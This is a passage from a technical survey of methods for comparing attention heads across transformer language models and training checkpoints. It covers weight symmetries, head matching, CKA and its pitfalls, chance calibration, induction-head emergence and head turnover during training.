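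Merging tokens into words loses any attention between tokens of the same word. For example, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "ability" back to "interpret" would appear to attend from a word to itself. When two prompts differ in length, *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks attention maps by averaging blocks of neighbouring cells, which keeps only the coarse pattern.

Entropy and template scores don't need matching cells, but the tokeniser still affects them. A model that splits text into more tokens has more places to spread its attention, so its entropy can be higher. The previous token is also more often part of the same word.

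### Why raw weights are not comparable

It might seem more direct to compare the weights that produce the maps, but two heads with very different query and key weights can have identical maps on every text. Let M be any matrix that has an inverse, and replace W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The attention scores depend on the weights only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, which stays the same:

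(W_Q·M)·(W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

The simplest case is reversing the sign of every query and key. In the earlier example of "the cat and the", the query (0, 3, 1, 0) becomes (0, −3, −1, 0) and the key (0, 2, 0, 0) becomes (0, −2, 0, 0). Their dot product is still 6. The cosine between the old and new query weights is −1, the lowest possible value, although the head works exactly as before.

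Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all settings of the weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if one can be converted into the other by reordering heads and changing the basis of their queries and keys and, separately, of their values and outputs. These changes of basis leave the products W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O unchanged, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) identifies these products as the quantities to compare.

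Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran and colleagues show that M can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with queries of length 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 64² = 4,096 to 64. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains that the single query-key product also becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance between tokens.

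That paper also gives a practical case in which ignoring the basis leads to a wrong answer. A rule that discards stored keys based on the cosine similarity between them can discard different keys for two weight settings that compute exactly the same function. The paper replaces the cosine with the average squared change in attention scores when one key is substituted for another. This distance is the same for both settings because it depends on how the keys affect attention scores.

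The products are still hard to compare between independently trained models because they are expressed in each model's own residual stream coordinates. A researcher would first have to find out how the two streams correspond. The products are easier to use for checkpoints of one run or for a model and its successor, which inherit the same coordinates.

### Choosing which heads to compare

For successive checkpoints, the simplest rule is to compare heads with the same index, meaning the same layer and number. For independently trained models, one can take each head in one model and look for the most similar head in the same layer of the other. Bali and colleagues define their measure in this way. They first average the similarity of head h in one model and head g in another over P prompts:

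s(h, g) = (1/P) · Σₚ cos(A_h(p), A_g(p))

They then take the highest value among the heads g in the same layer and average the result over the other N − 1 models:

stability(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ max_g s(h, g)

This is the head's best-match stability. Averaging over prompts before taking the maximum holds h to the same partner on every prompt. Choosing a new partner for each prompt would raise the score.

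Best matching allows several heads to share a partner. In the invented example below, the rows are three heads of model A and the columns are three heads of model B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

All three heads of model A are most similar to B1, so the average best match is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3 = 0.85. This high average doesn't reflect B2 or B3, since neither is the best match for any head in model A. For the heads of model B, the best matches are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, which average only 0.73. The average best match can therefore depend on which model you start from.

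One-to-one assignment pairs each head with a different head in the other model, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possible assignment. In the example, the best choice is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.70)/3 = 0.72. A1 isn't paired with its closest match, B1, because that would leave A2 with B2 and lower the average to 0.70.

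Best matching and Hungarian assignment both handle the arbitrary order of the heads, so if that is the only aim, Bali and colleagues are right that best matching makes assignment unnecessary. But assignment also tests whether two layers contain the same collection of heads, whereas best matching shows only whether each head has a counterpart. If most heads match the same partner, as in the example, a high best-match average is weak evidence that the layers as a whole are similar.

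One-to-one assignment can also be misleading. If model A has two copies of a previous-token head and model B has one, the second copy is matched to an unsuitable head, even though both models have the same kind of head. Reporting both averages, along with the number of different heads chosen as best matches, would reveal these cases.

Some methods combine the rules. *Learning Consistent Temporal Grounding between Related Tasks in Sports Coaching* (2026) matches two sets of heads in one model, one selected for generating answers and the other for verifying them. It first pairs each head that appears in both sets with itself, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match the rest so as to minimize total Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pairing by index makes sense because both sets come from the same model. With independently trained models, it would make some pairs arbitrary.

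A researcher can also search for a head's match in every layer, which is useful when the models differ in depth or when the matching head might have formed one layer earlier or later. However, the best score across all layers can never be lower than the best score within one layer, because the wider search still includes all the original candidates.

Comparing a head with more candidates can raise the best match's score by chance alone. Suppose every candidate has a true similarity of 0.60 to the head being matched, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 12 candidates will score about 0.68 on average, and the best of 144 will score about 0.73.

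### Baselines for a similarity score

A similarity of 0.85 means little without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Four checks help to separate specific resemblance from other causes.

| Check | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Untrained models of the same design | similarity due to the mask, the softmax and the architecture |
| Shuffled heads | similarity between any two heads in the layer |
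| Sink columns removed | how much of the score comes from shared sinks |
| Held-out prompts | how much comes from choosing and scoring partners on the same texts |

Heads in untrained models can be very similar. If the models' random weights are small, all the attention scores are close to 0 and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the available tokens. Two such heads have nearly the same attention map, so the cosine similarity between their maps is close to 1. Similarity could therefore fall during training even while both models were learning useful patterns.

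Shuffling the heads means pairing them at random within a layer. In the example with three heads, the average over all nine possible pairs is 0.58, so the one-to-one score of 0.72 is 0.14 above random pairing. Some of that difference comes from choosing the best of the six possible assignments.

One random draw may not be enough as a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random sets of heads as a control for its ablations. In Pythia 1B, removing the first set raised the measured score from 4% to 36%, but eight further sets gave an average of 8%, with a range from 0.65% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the first set was typical. The same caution applies to random pairs of heads, since a few unusual heads can distort a single draw.

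Scoring the chosen partner on held-out prompts corrects for luck in the choice. In the example with 12 equally good candidates, the winner scored 0.68 because its measurement errors happened to be favourable, but its expected score on new prompts would be 0.60. Bali and colleagues choose and score partners on the same 100 prompts, and they don't report a best-match score for untrained models or shuffled heads. Their comparisons between layers can still be informative, but the size of any one score is hard to interpret.

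A head's similarity to the other heads in its own layer is a useful baseline for judging its match in another model. If a head has a similarity of 0.85 with its partner in the other model but 0.80 with most other heads in its layer, the match isn't very specific. The same 0.85 is stronger evidence of a match when the head's similarity to the other heads in its layer is 0.30.

### The effect of training data

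Models can also resemble one another because they learned from similar data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide some early evidence for such an effect, although they compared layers within a model rather than separate models. For each pair of layers, they found the closest heads by total variation, averaged over 10,000 examples. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the closest heads in adjacent layers had a similarity of about 0.8. The weakest match scored below 0.5, and the fifth weakest scored about 0.6.

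Bhojanapalli and colleagues then asked whether this similarity between layers came from the architecture or from what the model had learned. They trained one 6-layer BERT model on Wikipedia and another on random data, and tested both on both kinds of data. The model trained on Wikipedia showed more similarity between layers on both. They concluded that the training data mattered more than the test data, and that learning natural language leads a model to compute similar attention in several layers.

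The comparison controls for architecture well, but the heatmaps show only the most similar pair of heads for each pair of layers, so they reveal little about typical heads. The score also includes any attention sinks, so the model trained on Wikipedia may have had stronger sinks, more similar patterns elsewhere, or both.

They also argue mathematically that random heads should be dissimilar, by proving that the pre-softmax scores of two random heads differ by a large amount relative to the size of the scores. But heads with very different scores can still have similar attention weights after the softmax. If two tokens have scores of 0.1 and −0.1 in one head and −0.1 and 0.1 in the other, the scores are exact opposites, but the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 in one head and 0.45 and 0.55 in the other, a total variation similarity of 0.90. The argument therefore doesn't rule out high similarity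 between untrained heads, and the experiment doesn't test for it, because both models were trained.

The experiment suggests using a model trained on random data as another baseline for comparisons between models. If two models trained on ordinary text have similar heads, comparing them with this baseline can help show how much of the similarity depends on learning language.

### CKA and what it measures

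*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks without matching their parts. Researchers usually apply it to a model's internal vectors, such as the residual stream, but it also works on other descriptions of how a model responds to a set of inputs.

Suppose both models receive the same n inputs. X contains one row of numbers for each input from the first model, and Y does the same for the second. The most common version, linear CKA, starts by computing two tables of dot products, K = X·Xᵀ and L = Y·Yᵀ. Each table records how similar every input is to every other input within one model. With C = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ, a matrix that subtracts averages, the score is

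HSIC(K, L) = tr(K·C·L·C)/(n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), computing it amounts to centring the two tables, flattening them and taking their dot product. CKA is therefore also a cosine, but it compares tables of inputs, whereas the earlier score compared tables of tokens.

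The tables are n by n whatever the width of the models, which allows comparisons between models of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues rely on this to compare models with different numbers of layers and heads. Rotating or reflecting one model's vectors, reordering their coordinates, or scaling them all by the same factor also leaves CKA unchanged. CKA is therefore unaffected by some of the differences that make raw weights hard to compare, but stretching some directions more than others can still change the score, even if the next layer's weights fully compensate.

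Subtracting the average causes a problem when the inputs are attention maps, because CKA then compares only how the maps change from one text to another. Suppose each row of X is one head's flattened map for one text, and all the texts have the same length. An ideal previous-token head has the same map for every text, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros. CKA is then undefined (0 divided by 0), even if both models have a perfect previous-token head.

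### Criticism of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA can be low for nearly identical representations and high for very different ones. CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose two models each give one number per input, so that linear CKA is the square of the correlation between their outputs. The first model gives 50 texts the value −1 and 50 the value 1. The second gives the same values, except that one text gets 101 instead of 1. This single difference lowers CKA from 1 to 0.04, although the other 99 values agree.

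Davari and colleagues prove a general version. They divide the inputs into two groups and shift one group further and further away from the other. CKA then approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖x̄‖²/E‖x‖² · √D

where ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, x̄ is the average vector of that group, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions over which the data vary. In the example with 100 texts, the limit is 1/99, or about 0.01. The two groups keep their internal structure, and a simple classifier may separate them as easily as before.

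The same problem appeared in real networks. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, moving the vectors for one class in a direction that didn't affect a classifier's ability to separate the classes made CKA fall quickly towards 0. The same classifier still had more than 90% accuracy on both the original and the altered vectors. Moving the vector for a single image had a similar effect, but only over a much greater distance.

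CKA can also be misleadingly high. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had relatively high CKA with one another, but their image filters were plainly different and not equally useful.

In another experiment, they trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs. They started with the grid of scores between all pairs of layers and chose new grids as targets, including ones shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin. The resulting grids closely resembled the targets, and accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different CKA scores.

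These networks were deliberately altered, and ordinary training may rarely produce such extreme cases. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA in general, and recommend using it with other measures. Their criticism matters most when nobody knows how a model was trained, or when a few inputs have much longer vectors than the rest.

### Calibrating scores against chance

Two models with nothing in common can still have a high CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance score rises with the width of the representations relative to the number of inputs. For vectors of independent random numbers, the expected linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With a width of 768, it is about 0.88 for 100 prompts and 0.07 for 10,000.

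Real representations usually vary along fewer directions than their full width, so their chance scores are lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the chance level depends on the number of these directions, or effective dimension. But a small set of prompts can still make independent models look similar. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilised with about 10,000 images, while a version more sensitive to close neighbours needed 30,000.

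Searching for the best match can also inflate similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues note that studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the maximum. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their maximum can be higher by chance. Likewise, a head's best match can score higher by chance when it has 144 possible partners instead of 12.

Their correction works with any similarity score. It keeps the first model's results in order and shuffles the inputs of the second, so that the response to one text is paired with the response to another. Recomputing the score many times gives its distribution by chance. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, including the real one. The calibrated score is

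s_cal = max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible one. If s is 0.85, τ is 0.70 and s_max is 1, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.30 = 0.50. If the researcher reports a maximum, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search and take a new maximum. All layers get the same shuffle, so that the relations between them stay intact.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to test the claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but found little evidence that models converge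 on the overall arrangement of inputs.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts the same procedure for all its measures, but *From Plato to Aristotle* questions its effect on CKA. Layers with a high effective dimension have the highest chance scores. When calibration takes a maximum over layers, these layers can set the threshold for the whole model, even if the best real match is elsewhere. If the threshold rises faster than the real scores as models grow, calibration can remove a genuine trend. The paper suggests debiased CKA, whose expected chance score is 0 for every pair of layers, to avoid this. The trend in ordinary CKA may therefore be real even though it disappears after calibration.

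For attention heads, shuffling the texts would also change what the score measures. Two previous-token heads have the same maps on every text of a given length, so their shuffled scores are as high as the real one and the calibrated score is 0. Two heads that respond to the content of each text would keep a positive score. This calibration can therefore show whether two heads react to the same words, but judging whether they share a positional pattern still requires a comparison with shuffled heads or untrained models.

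## How heads change during one training run

Researchers who followed heads through a single training run have reached different conclusions about whether the set of heads with a given property stays the same or keeps changing. Much of the difference comes from how they chose which heads to follow.

### When induction heads appear

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described the first well-known example of a sudden change. They followed models of many sizes through training and found that induction heads formed in a short window early on. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, had a small bump in the same window. The models also became much better at using earlier text, which they measured by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. The difference settled at about −0.4 nats (the unit of loss) in both small and large models.

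The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. To test this, Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that each key also contained part of the previous token's key. An induction head normally gets this information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With the modification, one-layer models went through the change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. For large models, the evidence remained mostly correlational.

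Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, investigated what determines the timing. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of text, and varied the number of sequences per training step (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens per sequence (the context size, C). At each of 30 checkpoints, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score among the model's heads. They then fitted straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the point of emergence. After adding Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, they arrived at

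U = e^13.26/(B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps before induction heads emerge. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little across three seeds.

Each Pythia training step contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. It also implies that the heads appear after fewer steps but more tokens when the batch is larger. Quadrupling the batch size, for example, means 40% fewer steps but 2.4 times as many tokens. Two runs with different batch sizes can therefore be at different stages of development after the same number of tokens.

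Repetition in the training text affected how quickly the heads strengthened, but had no significant effect on when they emerged. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which they controlled how often a token was repeated and how often the same token followed it again. When 10% of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, even if 90% of the tokens were repeats.

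### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

In three larger models, Xu tracked induction heads and heads that attend to the first token. Xu used the artificial sequences and attention ratios described earlier, with thresholds of 50 for induction heads and 30 for first-token heads. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model but gives eight for OLMoE in the limitations section.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
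|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Tokens at first checkpoint | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens when at least 3 heads pass for induction | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens when first-token heads reach 10% | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens when first-token heads reach 50% | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Final share of first-token heads | 58% | 81% | 76% |

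In all three models, induction heads appeared long before first-token heads made up half of all heads. Xu concludes that the two kinds of head form in separate transitions, with the second coming after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the first in OLMo and OLMoE. The order is convincing for these models, but the size of the gap depends on the checkpoints and the criterion used.

OLMoE already had its induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so we know only that they formed by then. In OLMo, one of the three final induction heads passed the threshold at 2 billion tokens and a second by 10 billion, but 23 billion was the first point at which three heads passed. The main comparison has no Pythia checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check in the same paper found a head with an induction ratio of 125 at 2.1 billion, so at least one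 induction head formed well before the token count in the table.

The share of first-token heads in OLMo jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But these checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, and Xu sampled none between them, so the change could have taken up to 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's training run. The share rose more gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to the mixture-of-experts design, but their training data may also have differed.

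The first two layers had no first-token heads at any checkpoint in any of the models. At 117 billion tokens, OLMo had 19 first-token heads, all in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0). By 264 billion, every layer from 2 upwards had at least one. An average over the whole model would hide this difference between layers.

Xu also looked for signs of change before a head had a recognisable attention pattern. The measure is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions in which a head's output varies across the test sequences:

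PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. A head whose output always lies along one direction scores 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions scores 20. For the head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the end of training, the score rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head's induction ratio was still only 0.2.

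The head then passed the induction threshold at 6.3 billion tokens, which Xu describes as a 12-fold lead. If this is the head that had a ratio of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, the lead was at most about fourfold. The participation ratio also rises in heads that develop other patterns, so a rise can show that a head is changing but not which pattern it will develop.

### Heads that gain and lose the induction pattern

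Xu tested whether the same heads remain induction heads during training, which counting them at each checkpoint doesn't show. The test compared the heads that passed the threshold at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

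These sets are small, with only three or four induction heads in each final model, so a single head can change the index considerably. For example, if one set has five heads and the other has four, sharing two gives an index of 2/7, or 0.29, while sharing three gives 3/6, or 0.50.

Individual heads are stronger evidence of turnover, because some crossed the threshold by a wide margin. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training, and another head rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, by contrast, new heads joined the set but none of the original ones dropped out.

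Xu then removed groups of heads by setting their output to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token on the artificial sequences. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with four to eight draws.

| Heads removed | Change when induction heads first appeared | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: faded induction heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
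| Pythia: final induction heads | – | −3.8 points |
| OLMoE: faded induction heads | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 points | −4.3 points |

Whether the faded heads still contributed to this task depended on what they had become. Pythia's three faded heads no longer contributed, and all of them now attended mainly to the first token. OLMoE's faded heads still contributed. Its two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, and removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Another now attended mainly to the first token, and removing it alone lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, no more than expected from the random controls.

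Another OLMoE head was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern. Removing it reduced induction performance by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. A head can therefore contribute to induction without having the induction pattern. Xu explains this by treating the search for an earlier copy of the current token as one step of the induction mechanism. The usual two-head mechanism does not require that step, so exactly how these heads contribute is still unclear.

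At the end of training, the models got only 4–5% of the artificial sequences right, so a 4-point drop is most of their accuracy on this test. Accuracy must have been higher when induction heads first appeared, since removing heads then lowered it by more than 10 points. The drops at the two stages are therefore not directly comparable. The duplicate-token result also comes from a single model trained with one seed.

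### Heads involved in recalling facts

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found turnover in a larger group of heads. They studied how the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B contribute to recalling 160 facts, such as Canada's capital or the director of a film. They used 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at 2,731 billion.

They assigned roles by tracing contributions, not by looking at attention maps. For each predicted token, they worked backwards from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. A head counted as active for a token if it lay on a route formed by these connections. Each head then received the first role in the table for which it was active more than 10% of the time.

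| Role | Tokens considered | Heads at first checkpoint | Heads in final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | whole sentence, all facts | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | subject and answer, all facts | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | answer for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Inactive | – | 911 | 601 |

The entity and inactive counts follow from the totals Hakimi and colleagues report. Every role gained heads, and the general heads stayed fairly consistent with those in the final model throughout training. The answer-specific heads changed the most, with a Jaccard index of only 0.2 between the last two snapshots.

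The last two snapshots are nearly 1.9 trillion tokens apart, about 70% of the whole training run, so this overlap does not show that heads change roles quickly. The overlap is also well above chance. If both sets had 99 heads, an overlap of 0.2 would mean 33 heads in common, while two random sets of that size would share about 10.

The definition of the role also makes turnover likely, because a small change in what a head contributes can move it to a different role. Suppose a relation has 14 facts, each with a one-token answer. A head that is active for one of them has a relation average of 1/14, or 0.07. This is below the 0.1 threshold, so the head can count as answer-specific. If it becomes active for a second fact, the average rises to 0.14 and the head becomes a relation-answer head.

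The model's answers were more stable than these roles. The correct answer was already the top prediction for 80% of the location facts by step 25,000, and for 80% of the facts about people by step 70,000. The last two snapshots are from steps 200,000 and 651,581, so the answer-specific heads kept changing long after the model could recall most of the facts.

### Heads with stable attention

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, found a group of heads that changed much less. They wanted to make training cheaper by replacing some heads' attention with a fixed map, and so looked for heads whose maps were similar on every text. They averaged each head's map over N texts of T tokens to get Ā, then calculated the variance

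s = 1/((N − 1)·T²) · Σₙ Σᵢⱼ (Aₙ(i, j) − Ā(i, j))²

where Aₙ is the head's map on text n. A low score means that the average map is a good substitute for the head's actual maps.

They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and selected the 36 heads with the lowest variance after a quarter of training and again after half. In each of three runs, the two sets shared 30 or 31 heads. Random sets of 36 would share about 9. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected sets would share about 13, because the selected heads were concentrated in the early layers. The full ranking of heads was also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

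Li and colleagues replaced the selected heads' attention with fixed average maps halfway through training and let the rest of the model, including those heads' value-output parts, continue learning. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended 0.77% higher than in an unmodified model. Replacing random heads from the same layers nearly doubled the increase, so the choice of heads mattered. But when they replaced the selected heads' attention at the end of training, with no time for the model to adapt, perplexity rose by about 8%. The remaining variation in a head's attention can therefore be useful even when it is small.

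A head can also have low variance because it spreads its attention widely. Suppose one head gives all its attention to one of two tokens, choosing each half the time. Its squared deviation from the average row is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Another head spreads its attention over 100 tokens, with each weight moving between 0.005 and 0.015. Its squared deviation is 100 · 0.005² = 0.0025, which is 200 times smaller, even though each weight's highest value is triple its lowest. The selected heads did spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers. They gave only 0.02% of their attention to the first token on average, so they were not attention sinks.

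### How the criterion affects apparent stability

One reason for the different results is the amount of training between checkpoints. Li and colleagues' checkpoints a quarter and halfway through training came at about 0.6 and 1.2 billion tokens. Their whole run lasted 2.5 billion tokens, only slightly more than OLMo 1B had seen by its first public checkpoint. Xu and Hakimi and colleagues compared models hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens apart. Li and colleagues' ranking also drifted during training. Its correlation with the final ranking was 0.87 to 0.90 at the quarter point and 0.95 to 0.97 at the halfway point.

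The Jaccard index also depends on the size of the selected set. Li and colleagues always selected 36 heads, while a fixed threshold allows the set to grow. When the set grows, the index falls even if no head leaves, as it did for OLMo's induction heads and Pythia's first-token heads.

| Heads | Earlier set | Later set | In both | Jaccard index | Earlier heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance heads (Li and colleagues) | 36 | 36 | 30–31 | 0.71–0.76 | 83–86% |
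| Pythia first-token heads (Xu) | 7 | 63 | 7 | 0.11 | 100% |
| OLMo induction heads (Xu) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 100% |
| OLMoE heads attending to the current token (Xu) | 37 | 44 | 15 | 0.23 | 41% |

Reporting how many heads stayed in, left and joined a group avoids misjudging its stability from the Jaccard index or the total alone. Pythia's first-token heads have the lowest Jaccard index of the four groups, although every head that joined the group remained in it. The number of OLMoE heads that attend to the current token rose only from 37 to 44, but 22 heads left the group and 29 joined.

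The property used to select heads also matters. A head can have low variance for many reasons, and its pattern can change considerably without the head losing this property, as long as the new pattern also varies little from text to text. An induction head has to attend to one particular position, and an answer-specific head has to contribute to one fact but few others, so these narrower properties are easier to lose. A model's set of low-variance heads could therefore stay stable while its set of induction heads changes. Testing this would require applying both criteria to the same checkpoints.

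### Changes in a few heads during grammatical learning

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in attention around the time a model learned a particular skill. Grokking is when a model performs well on its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. To look for something similar in ordinary language-model training, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They split the pairs by whether the relevant phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

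In a model with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% sooner on pairs with familiar phrases than on the others. The delay was 100 to 900 training steps for the five grammatical patterns in the main analysis. Randomly dividing the pairs into groups of the same sizes usually produced shorter delays, so the effect didn't come from group size. Muckatira and colleagues had excluded a sixth pattern, which showed no delay, from the main analysis.

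They then measured how much each of the model's 64 heads attended from the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical to the earlier word it depends on. They compared step 100 with the step at which accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases reached 80%, which was between 600 and 1,100. Attention to the earlier word increased mainly in a few heads. For agreement between words like "this" and "sketch", it rose by about 0.8 in one head of layer 2. The largest increases for the other patterns were between 0.35 and 0.63, all in layers 5 and 6. Attention to the earlier word fell in many other heads.

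The increases may partly reflect heads simply becoming previous-token heads, because in most of the published examples the relevant word comes directly before the other one. This doesn't fully explain the head in layer 2, whose increases for two kinds of subject-verb agreement were only 0.10 and 0.41. The comparison also starts at step 100, when the model had barely begun to learn, so it includes changes from before the delay. Muckatira and colleagues didn't remove the heads, so they can't show that the model relied on them for grammar.

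These heads probably changed before the model had induction heads. With batches of 512 sequences and a context size of 256, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form at about step 1,800, after all five grammatical transitions. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from models trained on different text.

### Measuring change through the weights

Attention maps can miss changes in what a head passes on. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used a measure that depends on all of a head's weights. The local learning coefficient estimates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a model's weights:

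λ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here w* is the trained weights, L is the loss, and E[L(w)] is the average loss over weights sampled near w*. n is the number of data points, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. A higher coefficient means fewer nearby weight settings work as well as the trained ones. The refined version varies the weights of one head and keeps all other weights fixed. Researchers can also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as code, to see which data a head is specialised for.

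Wang and colleagues measured this coefficient for each head in a small two-layer, attention-only transformer. The heads' coefficients separated during training, and heads with similar roles, such as induction heads, tended to follow similar curves. Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to detect specialisation without choosing an attention pattern in advance. But each head gets only one number, so two heads with the same value may do different things, and a head could change its role without a clear change in its coefficient.

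## What further training preserves, and how common descent is recognised

The attention heads in a finished model already have roles when developers train it further. How well the heads keep these roles depends on the new data and on how researchers measure a role. Some traces of the original model survive training on hundreds of billions more tokens, and researchers use these traces to work out which model another one derives from.

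### BERT before and after fine-tuning

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks and compared the attention maps of all 144 heads before and after. They measured the cosine similarity between each head's two sets of maps, averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task. On six of the seven tasks, the maps changed most in the last two layers. Fine-tuning raised performance by 35.9 points on average. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features, while earlier layers hold more general information that the fine-tuned models still use.

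The paper shows the similarities only as colours on heatmaps, so the size of the changes is unclear. Many heads attended mainly to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of sentences. This shared pattern raises the cosine similarity, so the earlier layers may have changed more than they appear to on the heatmaps.

Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads by making them attend equally to every token. Two of the fine-tuned models relied on the same pair of heads, although one was trained to judge how similar two sentences are and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These heads attended strongly to words that occur in both sentences. The two models started from the same BERT, so their head numbers correspond, and the match suggests that fine-tuning built on something these heads could already do.

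However, a head can have a clear pattern that the fine-tuned model doesn't need. In the original BERT, two heads linked words describing the same situation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models didn't lower accuracy on any task. Disabling certain other heads raised performance by up to 1.2 points.

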